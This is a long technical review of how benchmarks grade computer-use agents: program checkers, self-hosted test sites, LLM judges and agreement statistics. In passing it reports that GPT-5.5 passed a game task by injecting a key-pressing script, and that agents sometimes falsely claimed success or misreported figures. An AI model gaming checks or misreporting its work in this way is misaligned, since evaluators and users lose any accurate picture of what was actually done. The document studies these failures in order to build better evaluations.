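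On 98 tasks, all three models tested did worse when the follow-up came after they had finished. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 73.5% to 53.1%, mostly because it found the right new item but left the old one in place. In the main test, however, only 14.6% of updates required the agent to change a website that already met the original request. In the rest, the agent either hadn't finished the original request or had nothing to undo. The number of updates in a benchmark can therefore greatly overstate how often it tests whether agents revise finished work.

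*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) ties the change to what the agent has already opened. In its clinic task, the agent looks up the location of an appointment. The next time the agent requests a booking page, the software changes the location once, without announcing it. The agent can find the new location by returning to the original page.

Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 cases when the confirmation page showed nothing extra. With a reminder to check and a link to the appointment record, it booked correctly in 2 cases and followed the link in only one of the 16. With the new location on the page, it booked correctly in 15. These tasks have a definite answer, but it's debatable whether the failures without a reminder were mistakes, because people don't normally reread an address between choosing an appointment and confirming it.

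The team's insurance task gives the agent more reason to check, since the instruction refers to the policy in force at the time of approval. The policy limit changes after the agent has seen it, and the correct payment is

$$\text{payment} = \min(\text{claim} - \text{deductible},\ \text{current limit})$$

When the approval page gave no extra information, Opus 5 looked up the policy again and approved the right amount in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 5 approved the right amount in one case without extra information, and in nine when the page showed the current policy. The two tasks differ in too many ways to attribute Opus's better result to the wording alone. Still, an author who changes a fact during a run should give the agent some reason to check it again, such as a notification or a phrase in the instruction.

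Before any model attempts a task, Kadu and colleagues test that the change happens once, at the right moment, and does not alter other records. A scripted agent must complete the task, to show that it is still possible, and a deliberately careless one must fail. After each real run, a program checks that the old value appeared before the change and that the model received the information it was meant to see. The run counts as a success or failure only if both checks pass. In the expense claim example, these checks would exclude a run in which a software fault kept the new e-mail from reaching the agent. A check of only the final claim would count that run as the agent's mistake.

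With these precautions, the team found 11 defects in its own system, and for 7 of them the faulty code had already produced verdicts on agents. But the checks are incomplete. Another AI model created 39 deliberately corrupted run records, and EnvOS accepted 12 as clean, although the team disputes some of the labels. The main tests of EnvOS also covered only two workflows in a synthetic office.

### What six tasks and ten tasks can show

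Of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks, 6 test whether an agent asks the user questions and 10 test whether it responds to new information. The expense claim task tests both, so at most 15 tasks involve either skill. An agent could complete the other 93, or 86% of the benchmark, without asking a question or reacting to a message. A high overall score is therefore little evidence that an agent does either well.

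The separate scores don't help much because each group is so small. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each completed one of the six tasks that require a question. The paper still calls knowing when to ask a strength of Opus 4.7, which earned 52.0% of the partial credit compared with 43.1% for GPT-5.5. Over six tasks, that difference equals about half of one task's credit. An agent can also earn some of this credit without asking anything, because it covers everything else in those tasks, such as filling in the visa questionnaires.

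Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each completed three of the ten tasks with changing conditions. That is higher than their 13% to 14% on the whole benchmark, but with only ten tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. GPT-5.5 also reached a passing score in a browser game from this group by inserting a script that read the screen and pressed the keys. The run therefore didn't test whether the model can follow changing events, and XLANG Lab labeled it that way.

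Newer models are much better overall. Anthropic used *OSWORLD 2.0* as one of its benchmarks for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and the model completed more than 45% of the tasks. But the two groups of tasks are still the same size, and a benchmark would need roughly 90 tasks of each kind to distinguish a model that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time, by the usual formula for comparing two independent samples.

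### What the added context costs

Writing 90 such tasks would be expensive because each one needs believable documents, a working environment, a grading method and people to try it. XLANG Lab had language models propose tasks, but these tended to have unrealistic documents and string unrelated operations together. Interviews with professionals produced better ideas but were too expensive to use widely. Running the benchmark is also expensive. The best configuration in *OSWORLD 2.0*, with Claude Opus 4.8, cost about \$72 per task, or roughly \$7,800 for one pass through all 108.

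The context also reflects its authors' assumptions. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks, and research, education and creative work account for more than 40% of them. The expense claim, which involves a conference and a university talk, is a situation familiar to academics. MyPCBench has only one user, whose friends and workplace come from a famous television series, so a model may be able to guess some facts about him without looking them up.

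Task writers who invent both the records and the correct answer also decide which record a sensible person would trust. Independent reviewers can catch some of their mistakes. When two people reviewed a sample of 40 EgoUseBench tasks, both accepted 36 of them (90%), and at least one reviewer did not accept the other four.

Finally, these tasks test whether an agent can both find information and operate software. Jang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved 66% of the tasks involving one application but only 36% of those involving seven or more. Longer tasks offer more chances for every kind of error, so trouble finding information isn't the only explanation for the gap. But in more than a third of the failures the team classified across all models, the agent never opened an application it needed.

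EgoUseBench separates the two abilities more clearly. Six models attempted the same 200 tasks under three conditions. They succeeded in 86.1% of runs when the final requirements were written out, 64.2% when they received the complete video in advance, and 63.4% when the video arrived as they worked. The websites and goals were the same each time, so most of the drop came from having to work out what the user wanted, and very little from receiving the video gradually.

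A benchmark should test whether an assistant can find information, since that is part of its job. But if a single score covers both finding information and operating software, a developer can't tell which ability to improve. Other benchmarks could copy this comparison by running each task a second time with the missing facts in the instruction. For the expense claim, the second version would list every amount, code and identifier. An agent that succeeds only with the list can operate the expense system, but has trouble finding the facts or keeping track of them.

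## Checking the final state by program

An agent filing an expense claim has to find the figures and enter them in the right fields. A program can read those fields directly, regardless of how the agent filled them in. The result is reliable only if the evaluators control the machine and the websites the agent uses, and if the program tests what the user asked for and nothing else.

### From snapshot to verdict

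A run begins with a snapshot, a saved copy of a virtual machine's complete state. A separate snapshot for every OSWorld task would take up gigabytes, so Xie and colleagues restore a general one and then run the task's own setup commands. Once the agent has stopped and a script has saved its work, the verdict comes from a single comparison:

$$\text{verdict} = m\big(f(s_T),\, r\big)$$

Here $s_T$ is the state of the machine when the agent stops, $f$ is the function that fetches the relevant part, $r$ is the expected result and $m$ is the comparison.

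Depending on the task, the program checks a file, a setting, a database record, an element of a web page or the text of the agent's answer. If the user wants Amazon's cookies deleted, for example, the program reads the cookies stored in the browser. If the right answer changes over time, like a researcher's citation count, the program can look up the value at the moment of grading.

Applications often store this information in places that are hard to find or read. *OS-MAP* (2025), a paper on another desktop benchmark, reports that checking the final state took "substantial reverse engineering" of software and operating systems. For OSWorld, Xie and colleagues sometimes needed special tools, such as one that decrypts account information in the mail program Thunderbird. They also opened a debugging port in Chrome in advance so that a program could query the browser.

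### A checker for a commission sheet

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, used AI to generate 1,000 desktop tasks together with their checkers. In one of them, the agent calculates commissions in a spreadsheet with 20 sales records. The original instruction prescribes a nested IF formula, but a sales manager might write something more like this:

"Add Commission Rate and Commission Amount columns to the Sales sheet, and make them update when I change the sales. The rate is 10% above 20,000, 8% from 10,000 and 5% below that."

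The easiest checker to write compares the saved file with a reference file:

```
restore the snapshot
put commissions.xlsx in Documents and open it in Calc
let the agent work until it stops
press Ctrl+S

book = fetch commissions.xlsx
gold = commissions_gold.xlsx
pass if every cell in book has the same contents as in gold
otherwise fail
```

This exact comparison only accepts the formulas that its author happened to use. XLANG Lab found the same problem in OSWorld, where checkers had failed agents for spreadsheet formulas that did the same job as the expected ones. A better checker finds the columns by their headings and reads the calculated values:

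```
for each record in the Sales sheet of book:
    sales  = value in the sales column
    rate   = value under "Commission Rate"
    amount = value under "Commission Amount"

    right_rate = 10%  if sales > 20000
                  8%  if sales is from 10000 to 20000
                  5%  if sales < 10000

    fail unless rate equals right_rate
    fail unless amount is within one cent of sales * right_rate
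pass
```

The value check accepts any correct formula, but it also accepts numbers that the agent typed in by hand, which won't update. It would even pass a sheet from which the agent had deleted all the records, because the loop would have nothing to test. A third version makes sure the records are still there and then tries out the formulas on new sales figures:

```
fail unless all 20 original records are there with their original sales
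fail unless book passes the value check

for trial in 9999, 10000, 20000, 20001:
    copy = book with every sales figure replaced by trial
    recalculate copy in LibreOffice
    fail unless copy passes the value check
pass
```

The trial figures are at or next to the two thresholds, where mistakes are most likely. The table shows how the three checkers would grade six results, assuming none of the original sales figures is exactly 20,000.

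| What the agent leaves behind | Right verdict | Exact comparison | Value check | Check with trial figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference formulas | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Another formula that does the same | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| The two new columns in reverse order | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Typed-in numbers | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| 10% from 20,000 instead of above it | fail | fail | pass | fail |
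| No records at all | fail | fail | pass | fail |

The last version grades all six cases correctly without prescribing a formula. However, it fails an agent that enters the rate as the number 10 instead of 10%, which the manager might not mind.

*Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating checkers with AI, describes a similar improvement. In one task, the agent's program apparently has to locate damage on a plate. One checker tested only the program's interface, so it passed a placeholder that always returned the center of the plate. A better checker placed damage at known points and rejected the placeholder.

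Trial inputs only work if the result can be run. For other results, the author has to list the valid alternatives. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to join two CSV files (plain-text tables), but the instruction doesn't specify what to do with the header rows. XLANG Lab decided that the checker should accept every valid way of joining the files. In another task, the user wants two paragraphs double-spaced. The blank line between them may or may not end up double-spaced, depending on how the agent selects the text, and both results should pass.

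The author can find many of these problems by running the checker on results whose correct verdict is already known, as in the table. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen et al., 2026) tested AI-written checkers this way on 222 tasks. Its test cases include the reference solution, valid variants of it, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the checker. In a banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker whose list of permitted operations left out one harmless query. All nine valid solutions included that query, so the checker rejected them all. The model had never confirmed that its checker could pass a complete solution. This kind of mistake was common, and even GPT-6 Astra's checkers accepted only about two thirds of the valid solutions.

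Wrong results need as much thought as correct ones. A review prompt in *OS-Helix* (2026) lists states that should earn little credit, including the untouched starting state, an empty or partial result, an outdated file, and the right content in the wrong place. Checks for unwanted extras are easy to forget. An OpenComputer task that asks for four recipes and an index in the note-taking program Obsidian includes a check that the collection contains exactly five notes.

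### Why the environment comes first

All three commission checkers assume that the agent started with the same 20 records open in Calc. If it didn't, a better comparison won't help. In one OSWorld task, the user wants a screenshot inserted "to where my cursor is located". The setup script put the cursor on the ninth line by pressing the Down key eight times. According to XLANG Lab, this only works if the word processor has finished loading. Otherwise the cursor may be somewhere else, and an agent that follows the instruction can fail. The lab changed its setup so that the script waits for a file to open before it continues.

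Live websites are much harder to control. Epoch AI found that about 10% of OSWorld tasks rely on live data from the Internet. In one, the user wants the cheapest hotel in New York City for two adults next weekend. The checker locates elements on the TripAdvisor page by their exact XPaths, which give each element's position in the page's structure (for example, the second link in the third box). If TripAdvisor reorganizes the page, the checker can no longer find the elements, and even an agent that finds the right hotel will fail.

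*WebHarbor* (2026) found that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark on live sites, and that website changes had made 22% of WebVoyager's tasks outdated. An agent's score on live-site benchmarks therefore depends partly on the date and on the network it runs from.

XLANG Lab's repairs to OSWorld show how much maintenance tasks on live websites need. The lab rewrote some checkers to inspect a page's address instead of its structure, because addresses tend to change less often. It moved tasks from sites that blocked agents to similar sites, such as from the ticket seller SeatGeek to Ticketek. It also marked tasks that were likely to break again. One task required exporting a CSV file from speedtest.net, and no change to the checker could fix it after the site removed that feature.

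### Self-hosted copies

The benchmark in *OSWORLD 2.0* includes 31 self-hosted web services. Before a run, a script loads the site's starting data, such as the messages in an inbox, from a structured text file. The agent then uses the site through a browser, as a person would. When the agent stops, the evaluator reads the site's final data and any files the agent uploaded, so it doesn't need to find anything on a page. Each agent's data is separate, so several agents can use the same site at once without changing each other's tasks.

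Copies also make some realistic tasks possible. *WebHarbor* points out that benchmarks on live sites rarely include tasks behind a login, although much of what people do online requires logging in. Few banks would let evaluators run thousands of test agents on their real websites, but an agent can safely transfer money on a copy.

*WebForge* (2026) notes that controlled sites like WebArena's also lack the pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays of real sites, and it adds them back in its own generated sites. When *WAREX* (2025) introduced ordinary website and network failures into three existing web benchmarks, success rates fell significantly. A high score on a controlled copy may therefore overstate how well an agent would do on the real site.

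OSWorld 2.0 also renames most of its copied apps. Gmail becomes "MailHub" and Slack becomes "TeamChat", partly because an agent that closed a tab might otherwise go to the real Gmail. This is sensible, but a model's knowledge of Gmail may be less useful in MailHub.

Self-hosted benchmarks can also lose tasks over time, because somebody has to keep distributing the copies of the websites. *Web\$hell* (2026) left out 23 of the 812 tasks in a revised version of WebArena because the benchmark's copy of Wikipedia was no longer available to download.

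*UINavBench*, by Agrawal, Schoop and colleagues, tries a compromise on Apple devices. Its agents use real apps, and a script then undoes lasting changes, such as a new note in a cloud account or a podcast subscription. This preserves the real interface, but it rules out tasks that involve payments or side effects that a script can't undo. Even playing a song repeatedly in tests could make it look more popular than it is.

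The best approach is probably to copy every site whose data affects the grade and leave the rest of the web open. OSWorld 2.0 largely does this, since its agents can search the real web for help.

### The car-hire and zoom tasks

A checker can also be wrong because it tests too much or too little, even when the environment works perfectly. Epoch AI gives an example of each.

In the first, the user wants to see cars available at Boston's Logan Airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", sorted by number of seats. The instruction doesn't mention a time of day, but the checker requires 12 PM for both pickup and return. An agent that chooses 10 AM fails, although it has done everything the user asked. If the website suggests noon, most agents will pass and no one will notice the extra condition. The author should remove the condition, since the user gave no sign of caring about the time.

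In the second, a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big to click on and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The spreadsheet opens at 260%, and the checker accepts any lower value. Epoch's reviewers found that clicking one spot on the zoom bar could shrink the sheet to an unreadable 10%, which would pass. A zoom of 259% would also pass, but it would leave the user with the same problem. Here the checker lacks a condition that the request clearly implies.

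"A little bit" doesn't specify an exact number, but the author can choose a generous range, such as 80% to 200%, and ask a few people whether anything outside it would be acceptable. Some results near the limits will remain debatable, but this matters much less than passing a result of 10%, because few agents that understand the request will end up near a limit.

A checker can also test the right condition against the wrong answer. One OSWorld task asks for the "medium price" in a table, with empty values replaced by the average. The stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch's reviewers calculated 25.27. If they are right, an agent can pass only by making a mistake. When several strong agents return the same number and the checker rejects it, the task's author should redo the calculation.

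### Comparing answers by type

Some tasks end with an answer instead of a changed file, and small differences in wording can then cause false negatives. *WebChoreArena* describes how the original WebArena compared answers. The agent's text had to match the expected answer exactly, contain it, or mean the same thing according to a language model. An exact match rejects "Jan" when the expected answer is "January". A search for the expected text can accept a wrong answer, such as "17 orders" when the expected answer is "7".

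*WebArena Verified* (El hattami and colleagues, 2025) replaces these rules after an audit of all 812 tasks. Each checker specifies the type of value required, such as a date, a price or a web address, and converts the agent's answer and the reference answer to a standard form before comparing them. In an example from ServiceNow's documentation, the agent must report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023, and its answer mixes "Jan" and "Feb" with "March" and "April". The checker converts the months to full names in lowercase, compares the counts as numbers, and passes the answer. With one baseline agent, the revised benchmark produced about 11% fewer false negatives.

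The agent also has to return its answer in a fixed format and state whether it retrieved information, changed something or only opened a page. This prevents a false positive in the original benchmark, where an agent could pass some retrieval tasks by reaching the right page without reporting what was on it. No user would ask for this format, so the evaluator can put the requirement in the general prompt and leave the user's request unchanged. However, an agent could now open the page the user wanted and still fail because it mislabeled what it did.

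For actions on a website, the new checkers examine a recording of the traffic between the browser and the site. Evaluators can grade an old run again without restarting the site, and a new page layout doesn't affect the check. But the verdict then depends partly on how the agent did the task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a system called Baya that can publish a requested forum post without sending the browser request the checker expects, so the checker doesn't detect the post. The researchers therefore went back to checking the outcome for their comparison.

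### Reading application state in OpenComputer

Writing a program to check every desktop task is slow, so Wei and colleagues built one reusable inspection program for each of 33 applications. The programs average about 18 commands each, which report on the application's state, such as whether a photo has a certain tag. A task's checker is mostly a list of these commands with their expected results, with about seven checks per task. The same checks can grade agents that don't use the screen. On 343 suitable tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 73.0% of the time through the graphical interface and 67.2% from the command line, where it was more than four times as fast.

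Sharing code also means that one bug can affect many tasks. In a task for the photo program darktable, an agent imported three photos, rated them and gave them a tag. The checker marked four of the ten conditions as failed, all involving the tag. It looked for the list of tags in `library.db`, but darktable now keeps it in `data.db`. The search produced an error, which the checker counted as a missing tag. A checker should have a third verdict for such cases, besides pass and fail, so that evaluators can tell a broken check from a failed task.

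Wei and colleagues found the bug by having a language model judge the same run and investigating where its verdict differed from the program's. In 450 trial runs, they traced 76 disagreements to faulty checkers and repaired 68 of them automatically. This procedure can't find mistakes that the program and the model share.

The team then compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 tasks. The programs' verdicts matched the human ones on 113 tasks, and the model judge's matched on 95. Some errors are almost invisible in a screenshot. In one spreadsheet, the agent typed "alpha beta" into a single cell when the two words belonged in neighboring cells. This looked plausible on the screen, but a program could detect that the second cell was empty.

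The gap is too large to be chance, but the comparison favors programs because the team had already excluded tasks that a program couldn't fully check. Both methods also used the same list of conditions for each task. The results are therefore better evidence of how well a method detects that a condition holds than of whether the conditions match the user's request. A program that correctly tests for 12 PM would detect that condition and still give the wrong verdict.

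Programs aren't always more accurate than model judges. REAL, a benchmark built on replicas of popular websites, offers both a model judge and a program that inspects data stored in the browser. *WAREX* used the model judge because it was more accurate. A program's accuracy depends on whether it reads the right data, as the darktable bug also shows.

### Tasks without a fixed answer

Davydova and colleagues object that many useful tasks can't be checked by a fixed rule, such as searches for accommodation, flights and goods. Part of the problem is that live prices and availability change by the hour, but a self-hosted copy of the site can keep them constant. Another part is expecting a single answer. If the user wants a direct flight for under 300 dollars that arrives before noon, a program can test those three conditions and accept any flight that meets them.

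The objection is much stronger when the user's wishes are hard to turn into conditions. For example, a user might ask for a nice hotel for their parents' anniversary. A program can check the city and the dates, but if it checks only those, it would pass a bed in a hostel dormitory. The task writer could change the request to a four-star hotel with a rating of at least 9. That makes grading easy, but the agent then only has to set two filters, so the task no longer tests the judgment that made the original request useful.

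Benchmarks that rely on programs for grading tend to change or exclude tasks that are hard to check. OSWorld 2.0 made a task's instruction more specific or removed the task when it had too many valid results for a program or a tightly limited model judge to grade. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 generated tasks because at least one condition needed a visual judgment, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects two particular boxes. That is few compared with the 1,000 tasks they kept, but it probably understates how much program-based grading narrowed the benchmark, because they had also selected tasks for how easily a program could inspect the result.

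The remaining instructions can become very exact. One OpenComputer task asks the agent to arrange a piano piece for four instruments. It gives the pitch of every note for the viola and cello, the volume of each measure and the full path of each file. A musician who knew all that would already have done most of the arranging. The checks printed in the paper still count the notes without testing their pitch, so a viola part with wrong notes could pass unless another check tests for them.

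Checking only the final state also misses conditions on how the agent gets there. *Veritas* describes a customer-service task in which the agent has to verify a customer's identity. One checker passed a run because a date of birth appeared in the conversation, although the database contained no record of an identity check. A better checker looked for that record, which a proper identity check leaves, and failed the run. But if a user asks an agent to read a contract carefully before signing it, the signed contract will look the same whether or not the agent read it carefully, so the evidence can only come from the trajectory.

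## Judging a run with a language model

A person could go through the screenshots to check whether an agent read the contract before signing it. Many OSUniverse tasks also need this kind of review because they have no fixed answer. But developers may rerun a benchmark after every change to an agent, and one round of OSUniverse with eight agents produces 1,280 runs. Davydova and colleagues therefore used a language model to review the runs.

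### What the judge receives

Every OSUniverse test has at least one check, and the agent has to pass all of them. The four types of check each send the judge different evidence.

| Check | What the judge receives | Suitable task |
|---|---|---|
| Returned result | The agent's answer and the expected answer | Look up a fact and report it |
| Final screenshot | The last screenshot and a description of how the screen should look | Open a particular application |
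| Command output | The output of a command run on the machine and a description of the expected output | Edit a text document |
| Expected flow | Every screenshot, action and comment, and a description of the expected course of events | Open a terminal, do some work in it and close it |

The command-output check is the closest to a checker. For example, after an agent edits a document, a command can convert the file to Markdown so the judge can compare it with the description. The command retrieves the exact text, and the judge can ignore harmless differences in wording. But Markdown leaves out most fonts and colors, so the judge wouldn't notice a heading in the wrong color.

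A final screenshot can look right even if the agent never saved the file. It also can't be used to grade the terminal task, because closing the terminal leaves the desktop looking much as it did at the start. That task needs the expected-flow check, which is the most demanding because the judge must process all the screenshots at once. Davydova and colleagues chose Google's Gemini models because they can read images and accept very long inputs.

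In all four types, the judge works from a description that the task's author wrote. This is much easier than deciding from the instruction alone what counts as success, as most judges of web agents have to do.

### Two or three disagreements per run

To test the judge, Davydova and colleagues reviewed eight runs of the full benchmark by hand, apparently one for each agent they had tested. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, its verdict differed from the human one on one to four of the 160 tests in each run, an average of 1.64%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the verdicts differed on none to five, an average of 1.09%. These averages amount to 21 and 14 disagreements in 1,280 tests, which is too small a difference to show that Pro is the better judge.

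Davydova and colleagues conclude that evaluators can compare agents reliably without checking the runs by hand. This is reasonable for strong agents, but less so for weak ones. An average of 1.64% is two or three tests per run. Three false positives would be less than 3% of the best agent's 109 passes, but 16% of the weakest agent's 19. Ten of those 19 passes were on Paper tasks, the easiest kind.

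With so few successes, a judge can agree with the reviewers on most runs even if it can't recognize a success. If those 19 passes were all correct, a judge that marked every run as a failure would still agree with the reviewers on 141 of the 160 tests, or 88%. The published rates don't separate false positives from false negatives, so we can't tell how many of the weakest agent's passes were wrong. The software for reviewing runs also displays the judge's scores, which may have influenced the reviewers.

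### Precision and Cohen's kappa

Other measures of agreement are more informative when most runs fail. Suppose that a judge grades 200 runs, of which people consider 20 successful:

| | People: pass | People: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Judge: fail | 4 | 171 | 175 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The judge agrees with people on 187 runs, or 93.5%. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are correct:

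$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false positives}} = \frac{16}{25} = 64\%$$

Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that it passes, here 9 of 180, or 5%. The same nine mistakes result in a precision of 64%, which sounds much worse than a false-positive rate of 5%.

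Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would occur if the judge gave out the same number of passes at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \frac{25}{200}\cdot\frac{20}{200} + \frac{175}{200}\cdot\frac{180}{200} = 0.8$$

With $p_o = 0.935$, kappa is 0.675. A judge that marked all 200 runs as failures would agree with people 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

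*AgentLTL* (2026), a paper on agents that call software tools, gives a real example of this gap. A model judge and a program each checked whether agents' answers were based on evidence from the agents' tools. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 answers, but kappa was only 0.09. The judge accepted 6.4% of the answers and the program accepted 20.9%, so most of their agreement came from answers that both rejected.

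Kappa and precision also depend on the mix of successful and failed runs the judge grades. If the judge in the table graded 100 successful and 100 failed runs, with the same recall and false-positive rate, it would pass 80 of the successes and 5 of the failures. Its precision would rise from 64% to 94% and its kappa to 0.75, but its raw agreement would fall to 87.5%. Any one of these figures is therefore hard to interpret without the share of runs that succeeded.

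### WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, as an early judge for its benchmark. Only 22.3% of the benchmark's tasks have a stable list of correct answers, and the rest ask for things like summaries or current ticket prices. The judge received the task, the agent's answer and the most recent screenshots.

Three people labeled 300 runs for comparison. GPT-4V agreed with their combined verdict 75.3% of the time (kappa 0.51) when it saw only the last screenshot, and 85.3% of the time (kappa 0.70) when it saw every screenshot. Before discussing their differences, the three people also scored 0.7 for agreement with one another on a related measure for three raters, so on these runs GPT-4V agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another.

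The team also tried other models as judges and found that each gave its highest score to the agent built on the same model. The agent built on Claude 3 Opus scored 61.6% when Claude judged it and 52.8% when GPT-4V did. An evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing a judge from a different developer than the agent's, although this is hard to do in a benchmark that compares models from all the main developers.

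As agents improved, their runs became longer, often more than 100 screenshots for OpenAI's Operator. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, found that WebVoyager's judge became much less accurate on long runs, where it had too many images to consider. It also tended to believe agents that falsely reported success. Their own judge, WebJudge, works in three steps:

1. A model lists the key points of the task. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
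2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and the software keeps those above a threshold.
3. The model decides whether the agent succeeded, based on the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions.

Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on runs by six agents on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, it agreed with human labels 85.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge. WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high even in runs of 80 steps.

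WebJudge's success rates for agents differed from the human ones by only 3.8 percentage points on average, but similar rates can hide disagreements about individual runs. For an agent called SeeAct, people found a success rate of 30.7% and WebJudge found 30.0%, yet they disagreed on 14.7% of the runs. WebJudge's false positives and false negatives nearly canceled out for SeeAct, but they may not for another agent.

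WebJudge also ignores the agent's final answer. This prevents a false claim of success from affecting its judgment, but it may miss a wrong answer, such as when the agent finds the right page and then reports the wrong price. It is therefore better suited to tasks that end in an action than to requests for information.

### How the Universal Verifier works

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, from April 2026, uses both the final answer and the screenshots, and checks one against the other. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a procedure that amounts to the following:

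1. Write a rubric from the task alone, with a number of points for each criterion.
2. Score every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
3. For each criterion, select the few most relevant screenshots and extract the evidence from them.
4. Use the evidence to decide which criteria apply and to correct any false assumptions in the rubric.
5. Score the criteria, trusting the screenshots over the agent's own account.
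6. Look for side effects that the user didn't ask for.
7. Decide whether the agent achieved the user's goal, and record what went wrong at which step.

The first step matters because in early versions the model wrote and scored the rubric together, and chose criteria that fit what the agent had done. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement in kappa during development to better rubrics.

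Selecting screenshots for each criterion keeps the judge from missing early evidence. In one task, the agent must find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. Screenshot 9 scores 10 for identifying the product and 0 for buying it, and screenshot 13 scores the reverse. A judge that saw only the end of the run could confirm that the agent had chosen a face wash, but not that it was the recommended one.

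The Universal Verifier also scores each run against the rubric twice, first from the agent's text and actions and then with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores may reveal a false claim by the agent. For example, one agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, although the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. The whole process takes 65 calls to a language model for a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

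The result includes two separate judgments. The process score measures how well the agent worked, and the outcome score records whether the user got what they wanted. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{earned points}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{maximum points}_i}$$

Here $A$ is the set of criteria that apply. Some criteria depend on a condition, such as whether a flight exists. Rosset and colleagues count a process score of at least 0.8 as a success.

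In a task about a concert in Nashville, the choice of rubric determined whether the agent passed. The user asked for a live event on Eventbrite and songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required the ticket price and links to the event and the songs, which the user had not requested. The agent earned 5 of 9 points, or 0.56, and failed. Without those three criteria, it earned 5 of 6, or 0.83, and passed.

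The outcome score is yes or no, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall can earn full process credit, but it fails on outcome. If an agent is asked only to compare shipping times but also adds the item to the shopping cart, it fails on outcome and loses part of its process score.

The two scores can differ widely. For a GPT-5 agent on WebTailBench, another web benchmark, the Universal Verifier gave a success rate of 63.5% by process and 39.9% by outcome. The outcome score is better for a benchmark's main result, because a well-conducted search is of little use to a user who doesn't get the product. The process score is more useful to developers, who need to know whether the agent or the website was at fault. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) judges process in more detail. At every step, a model decides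 which sub-goal the agent is working on, whether it's feasible, and whether the agent has made progress.

### How closely it agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues released their human labels as CUAVerifierBench, which has two sets of runs, both by the small agent Fara-7B. Microsoft's own annotators labeled 140 runs on WebTailBench. Annotators working with the company Browserbase labeled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web, with at least two people labeling each run. The table compares the judges' outcome verdicts with these labels. FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates.

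| Judge and model | Internal set: FPR | FNR | Kappa | Browserbase set: FPR | FNR | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

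Rosset and colleagues claim a false-positive rate near zero for the Universal Verifier, compared with at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and at least 22% for WebJudge when those two judges use older models. With GPT-5.2, those two judges pass far fewer failed runs but reject many more successful ones. The Universal Verifier also rejects nearly a third of successful runs.

The improvement comes from both the verifier's design and the model it runs on, although the paper attributes it to the design alone. On the internal set, the Universal Verifier running on GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge on the same model, so the design does make the judge more accurate. But the verifier's false-positive rate with GPT-4o was still 36%, so the very low false-positive rate also depends on a strong model.

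The human labels are a more serious problem. Rosset and colleagues used the internal set while developing the verifier, so the verifier's results on that set are probably somewhat inflated. The Browserbase labels in the table come from annotators who had already seen the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons.

These annotators had first judged the runs without that information. The verifier's kappa against those first labels was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs they had labeled successful. After seeing the verifier's reasons, the annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. The published error rates imply that the share of runs labeled successful fell from about 28% to 17%.

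Some of these changes were clearly right. In one task, the user wanted the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the filters correctly but chose the wrong car, and an annotator noticed only after the verifier pointed out a cheaper one in the results. But people may also defer to a confident, detailed explanation. The team could have separated the two effects by showing some annotators a plausible argument for the wrong verdict, or by asking new annotators to settle the changed cases without knowing the verifier's verdict.

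The changed labels also affect the comparison with the other judges. If WebVoyager's judge and the annotators both passed a run, and the annotators then changed their label to a fail, the judge's pass became a false positive.

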